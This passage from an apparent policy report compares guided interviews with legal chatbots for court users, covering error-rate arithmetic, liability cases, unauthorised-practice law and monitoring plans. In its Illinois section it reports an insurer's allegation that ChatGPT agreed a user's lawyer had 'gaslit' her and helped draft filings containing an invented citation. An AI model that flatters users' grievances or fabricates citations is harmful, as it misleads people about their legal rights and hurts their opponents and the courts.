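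The 400 probably have harder cases, though. If the chatbot gets 20 per cent of them wrong, that threshold falls from nine to four. The interview also has to recognise people it doesn't cover. If it fails to screen out more than 53 of the 400 and gives them a useless document, the combination does worse than the chatbot alone.

Suppose the 400 go home and ask a general chatbot that gets 15 per cent of their answers wrong. Together, the interview and the general chatbot then give 928 right answers and 72 wrong ones, still better than a court chatbot that answers all 1,000 and gets 100 wrong. If users already have a decent chatbot, a deployer may therefore do more good by building an accurate interview for the most common cases than by offering another chatbot.

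### Conditions to check

A deployer will rarely know *c* and *g* exactly, but it can check the conditions that determine them.

| Condition | Favours fixed questions and rules | Favours an open conversation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Most cases have one right answer | Most cases depend on judgement | Write the decision table and estimate how many users fall in rows that need a judge |
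| Harm | A mistake can lose a right for good | The user can try again at little cost | Ask what someone can do the day after discovering the mistake |
| Spotting mistakes | Users have no way to tell | Users can tell at once | Show testers a planted mistake and count who notices |
| Volume | Many people have the same problem | Few people share any one problem | Count filings or calls by type |
| Changes in the law | Rare, or on known dates | Frequent and irregular | List the last ten changes and their dates |
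| Staff | Someone can update the rules | Someone can also read a regular sample of conversations | Put the hours in a named person's work plan |
| Use of general chatbots | People ask one and still file the wrong thing | People ask one and get by | Ask people at the counter what they have already tried |

A user who catches a mistake loses only time. But Tan, Paterson and Webb (2025) point out in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Small Value Consumer Claims* that consumers may lack the time or experience to verify a chatbot's output, and may not even know what their claim is.

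The number of users matters because building an interview takes the same amount of work however many people use it. If one takes 300 hours to build and 50 people a year need it, that is six hours per person in the first year, and a member of staff could help each of them in less time. With 5,000 users, it is less than four minutes each. Some rare forms are probably not worth automating.

The better design can depend on how often the rules change. Officials update the poverty guidelines at about the same time every year, so staff can prepare to update a guided interview and rerun its tests. Some legal aid offices change their priorities from week to week, and a coded version may be out of date by the time a programmer finishes it. For those priorities, a model that reads the current text is a better choice, as long as staff see its mistakes.

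A shortage of staff time can rule out an open-ended chatbot. Someone has to read its conversations for as long as it is online, whereas a guided interview needs work when the law changes. A small charity that can spare a lawyer for one week a year can maintain a short interview, but it can't responsibly run a legal chatbot.

A constrained workflow is the clear choice when the rules are fixed and the harm is severe. An open conversation is usually good enough when the rules are vague and the harm is mild. When the rules are vague but the harm is severe, neither design is safe alone, and the deployer should pay for a person who can help and use software to save that person's time.

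Before building either tool, a court should ask whether it can simplify the procedure. Richard Schauffler, a consultant quoted by Markovich, objects that automating an overly complicated process leaves it just as complicated. Bednarz and colleagues suggest that companies suing over debts and landlords seeking evictions be required to disclose key information when they file. That would save every defendant some work, including those who never find the court's website.

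### Four tasks

A constrained workflow suits calculating a filing deadline because code can do it perfectly, the rules cover nearly everyone, and a late answer may lose the case. Suppose, in an invented state, that a defendant has 20 days to answer after receiving the papers by hand, or 25 days after the court posts them, and that a deadline falling on a weekend moves to Monday. If the papers are handed over on Tuesday 10 November 2026, the answer is due on Monday 30 November. If they are posted that day, the 25th day is Saturday 5 December, so the answer is due on Monday 7 December.

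The deployer should therefore have a fixed program calculate the date and keep any chatbot from generating one. The main remaining risk is that users enter the wrong starting date, such as the date printed on the letter. The program can reduce this risk by asking how the papers arrived, or by taking the date from the court's records. People value having their records looked up. Use of Los Angeles Superior Court's traffic tool more than tripled after the court redesigned it to look up each person's ticket, according to Bednarz and colleagues. Anyone who isn't sure of the date, or whose deadline has passed, needs a person they can call.

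A guided interview suits fee waiver applications. The rules for the benefits and income grounds are fixed, many people apply, and the figures change on a predictable date. A mistake is usually less serious than a missed deadline, because the applicant may be able to correct the form or appeal. Although an open-ended chatbot might be acceptable on severity alone, there is little reason to accept its extra errors when the interview is cheap to build and test. A chat beside the interview could explain what "household" means, as long as it can't change the answers.

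The personal statement for a protection order is different for each person, so a fixed list of answers can't supply it, and a mistake can put someone in danger or damage their credibility in court. An interview should first ask fixed questions about dates, injuries, weapons, threats and children, and show emergency contacts throughout. A language model can then point out gaps, such as an incident with no date, but it should leave the wording to the applicant, who has to swear to it. Lauritsen and Westermann's test, in which a model added the word "essential" to a description of a ruined computer, supports this limit.

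An advocate should read the statement before the applicant files it. If no advocate is available at night, the tool can still collect the answers and give a hotline number. The deployer also has to decide what to store, because an abuser with access to the applicant's phone might read a saved conversation.

A language model is suited to helping people find the right office, provided that it can choose only from a list of real offices that staff keep up to date. Classifiers like Oregon's already work this way. People describe their problems in their own words and often don't know the legal name for them. If they call the wrong office, someone there will usually tell them so, and they lose perhaps half an hour. The tool should still ask everyone whether they are in danger or have received court papers with a date on them, because in either case a wrong referral can do serious harm.

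### Who pays for a wrong answer

The Civil Resolution Tribunal, the Canadian tribunal that offers the Solution Explorer, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot said that customers could claim the reduced fare for bereaved relatives within 90 days of the date on the ticket. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and claimed the reduced fare, but the airline refused because its policy didn't allow claims after travel. The chatbot's reply had included a link to a page with this policy.

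Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had been negligent in making it, that relying on it was reasonable, and that this caused a loss. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's own website, and found no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. He calculated that the flights should have cost C$979.48 and awarded Moffatt the C$650.88 overpayment, plus interest and fees.

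The decision treats a chatbot like any other web page, so the same reasoning would apply to a guided interview that encodes a rule incorrectly. It also suggests that a link to the correct rule won't protect a deployer whose tool states the wrong one.

But a small claims tribunal decided the case on little evidence, because the airline didn't explain how its chatbot worked or produce the contract terms it relied on. The duty of care came from the commercial relationship between a company and its customer, and a court or charity offering free help has no such relationship with the people it helps. The chatbot apparently had no warning like the one on Alaska's, and a warning might make it less reasonable to rely on the answer. Blank and Osofsky found that people in the United States have little protection when the tax agency's tool misleads them.

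Regulators can also act against American companies over what they promise. According to Bednarz and colleagues, the Federal Trade Commission took action in 2024 against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" and failed to deliver it.

### Practising law without a licence

Every American state restricts who may practise law, but there is no agreed definition of practising law. The usual test separates legal information, which anyone may give, from legal advice, which only a lawyer may give. Most jurisdictions treat unauthorised practice as both a civil and a criminal offence. Bednarz and colleagues report that enforcement is rare and often follows complaints from lawyers rather than reports of harm to consumers. They argue that the uncertainty discourages people from building useful tools.

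Fixed rules don't necessarily put a tool outside these laws. A guided interview that marks box 5b has chosen a legal ground for the user, and regulators may see choosing a form or a ground as legal advice. In September 2025 Colorado's regulator of lawyers announced when it would not prosecute companies and other non-lawyers who offer legal technology. The ABA Journal described the policy as the first of its kind. To qualify, a provider must:

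- involve a lawyer, either to supervise the work or to oversee compliance
- tell users that it is not a lawyer or law firm
- disclose its privacy practices and get the user's informed consent
- avoid misleading claims about its service.

The policy excludes any matter that could lead to imprisonment, affect a child's safety or end someone's parental rights, even if the only help given is with choosing a form. It therefore wouldn't cover a company's tool for protection orders when a child's safety was at stake. A minority of the drafting group opposed the exclusion because the need for help in these cases is so great. The policy also doesn't change the law, prevent private lawsuits or bind future regulators, and it has no effect in other states.

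A case in Illinois may clarify how these laws apply to chatbots. Kalish (2026) sets out the claims in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability insurance claim in January 2024, and a year later her lawyer told her she couldn't reopen it. The insurer alleges that she uploaded the lawyer's messages to ChatGPT, which agreed that he had "gaslit" her, and that she then fired him. It says she used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings across two lawsuits, including one with an invented citation. The insurer sued OpenAI for $10.3 million in March 2026, according to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*.

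OpenAI calls ChatGPT a helpful tool that improves access to justice, and argues that it predicts words and can't have the knowledge or intent needed to interfere with a settlement. The insurer replies that OpenAI is the defendant and is responsible for its product. A 1917 Illinois law bans corporations from providing legal services, but the insurer relied on an older law written for unlicensed individuals. Kalish considers the 1917 law the more obvious fit, so a ruling on the older one may leave the main question open. The case was still pending in October 2026.

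Dela Torre's opponent is suing over ChatGPT because of what the filings cost it, so deployers should consider claims from their users' opponents as well as from users. A court or charity that invites legal questions would also find it harder than OpenAI to argue that its chatbot is a general tool that people happen to use for law.

New York legislators have proposed a more direct rule. As first drafted, their bill would have let users sue an organisation if they were harmed after its chatbot gave advice that only a licensed professional may give, according to CLEAR's *New York bill on AI and unauthorized practice of a profession*. JD Supra's *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice* explains that telling users the chatbot wasn't human would not have removed the liability. Bloomberg Government's opinion article *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot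 Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) objected that courts would have to guess where information ends and professional practice begins.

The New York State Senate's amended *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) defines a chatbot to include any software that simulates human-like conversation in response to user input. That would probably cover a scripted chatbot, and perhaps a guided interview presented as a text chat. The amendment identifies the professions it covers by their licensing laws, so a deployer would have to check whether lawyers are included. The Senate sent the bill to its Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, the last step recorded in LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025).

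The definition of an AI system in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 includes only software that infers how to produce its output, and the Act's introduction excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons". The Act therefore covers a chatbot built on a language model, but not a guided interview whose rules lawyers wrote. The chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with AI. In a combined system, the Act would apply at least to the part that uses the model. It is less clear how the Act treats rules that a model drafted and a lawyer approved, since the lawyer did not define them alone. A deployer that relies on the exclusion should record who wrote each rule. The exclusion does not protect it from ordinary claims like Moffatt's.

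### Before release

The deployer should write its test set before it chooses a design, and use the same questions to test the alternatives, which might include the existing paper form, the staff at the counter and a popular general chatbot. Without those results, nobody can tell whether a new tool with a 5 per cent error rate is an improvement. Some test cases should fall outside the tool's scope, so that the right response is to refer the person elsewhere. The tool fails these cases if it answers them, even correctly.

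The deployer should also decide in advance when the tool must refer the user to a person. Good triggers include a deadline within a few days, any threat to safety, a child custody issue, and a user who has answered "not sure" twice. The referral has to lead to an office that is open and expects the call. Staff can test this by following the referral at different times of day, and later by asking the office how many referred users reached it.

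Finally, the organization offering the tool should write down what would make it withdraw the tool, and name someone with the authority to do so. A limit is easier to agree on before anyone has a reason to defend the tool. New York kept its MyCity chatbot online for about 22 months after reporters published the chatbot's mistakes.

### After release

A court that runs a chatbot needs to check a random sample of its conversations regularly. Suppose a lawyer grades 100 each month and the court suspends the chatbot if 6 or more contain a wrong answer. If the true error rate is 2 per cent, the court will suspend the chatbot unnecessarily in about 1.5 per cent of months. If the rate has risen to 10 per cent, there is a 94 per cent chance that the court will suspend it in the first month. At 5 per cent the chance is only 38 per cent a month, so a court that considers 5 per cent unacceptable needs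 a larger sample or a lower limit. The grading takes a little over eight hours a month at five minutes per conversation.

If the chatbot gives one person a wrong deadline, the court should switch off that topic the same day rather than wait for a monthly count of mistakes, and it should search the transcripts for other people the chatbot misled. When the supplier changes the model, the court should also take the chatbot offline until it has passed the tests again.

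A guided interview can have an expiry date. For example, the fee-waiver program could stop working on the day new income limits take effect unless a staff member has confirmed the update. Users would then see a telephone number and a link to the current paper form. This is less convenient than an interview but safer than one with last year's limits.

A deployer that keeps logs has a responsibility to read them. The insurer in the Illinois case alleges that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's conversations from monitoring chats, and Johnson's warning about known mistakes applies to any deployer that leaves its transcripts unread. A deployer that can't afford to review conversations should offer only the interview. It could delete the conversations quickly to protect users' privacy, but then it would have no way to find its errors.
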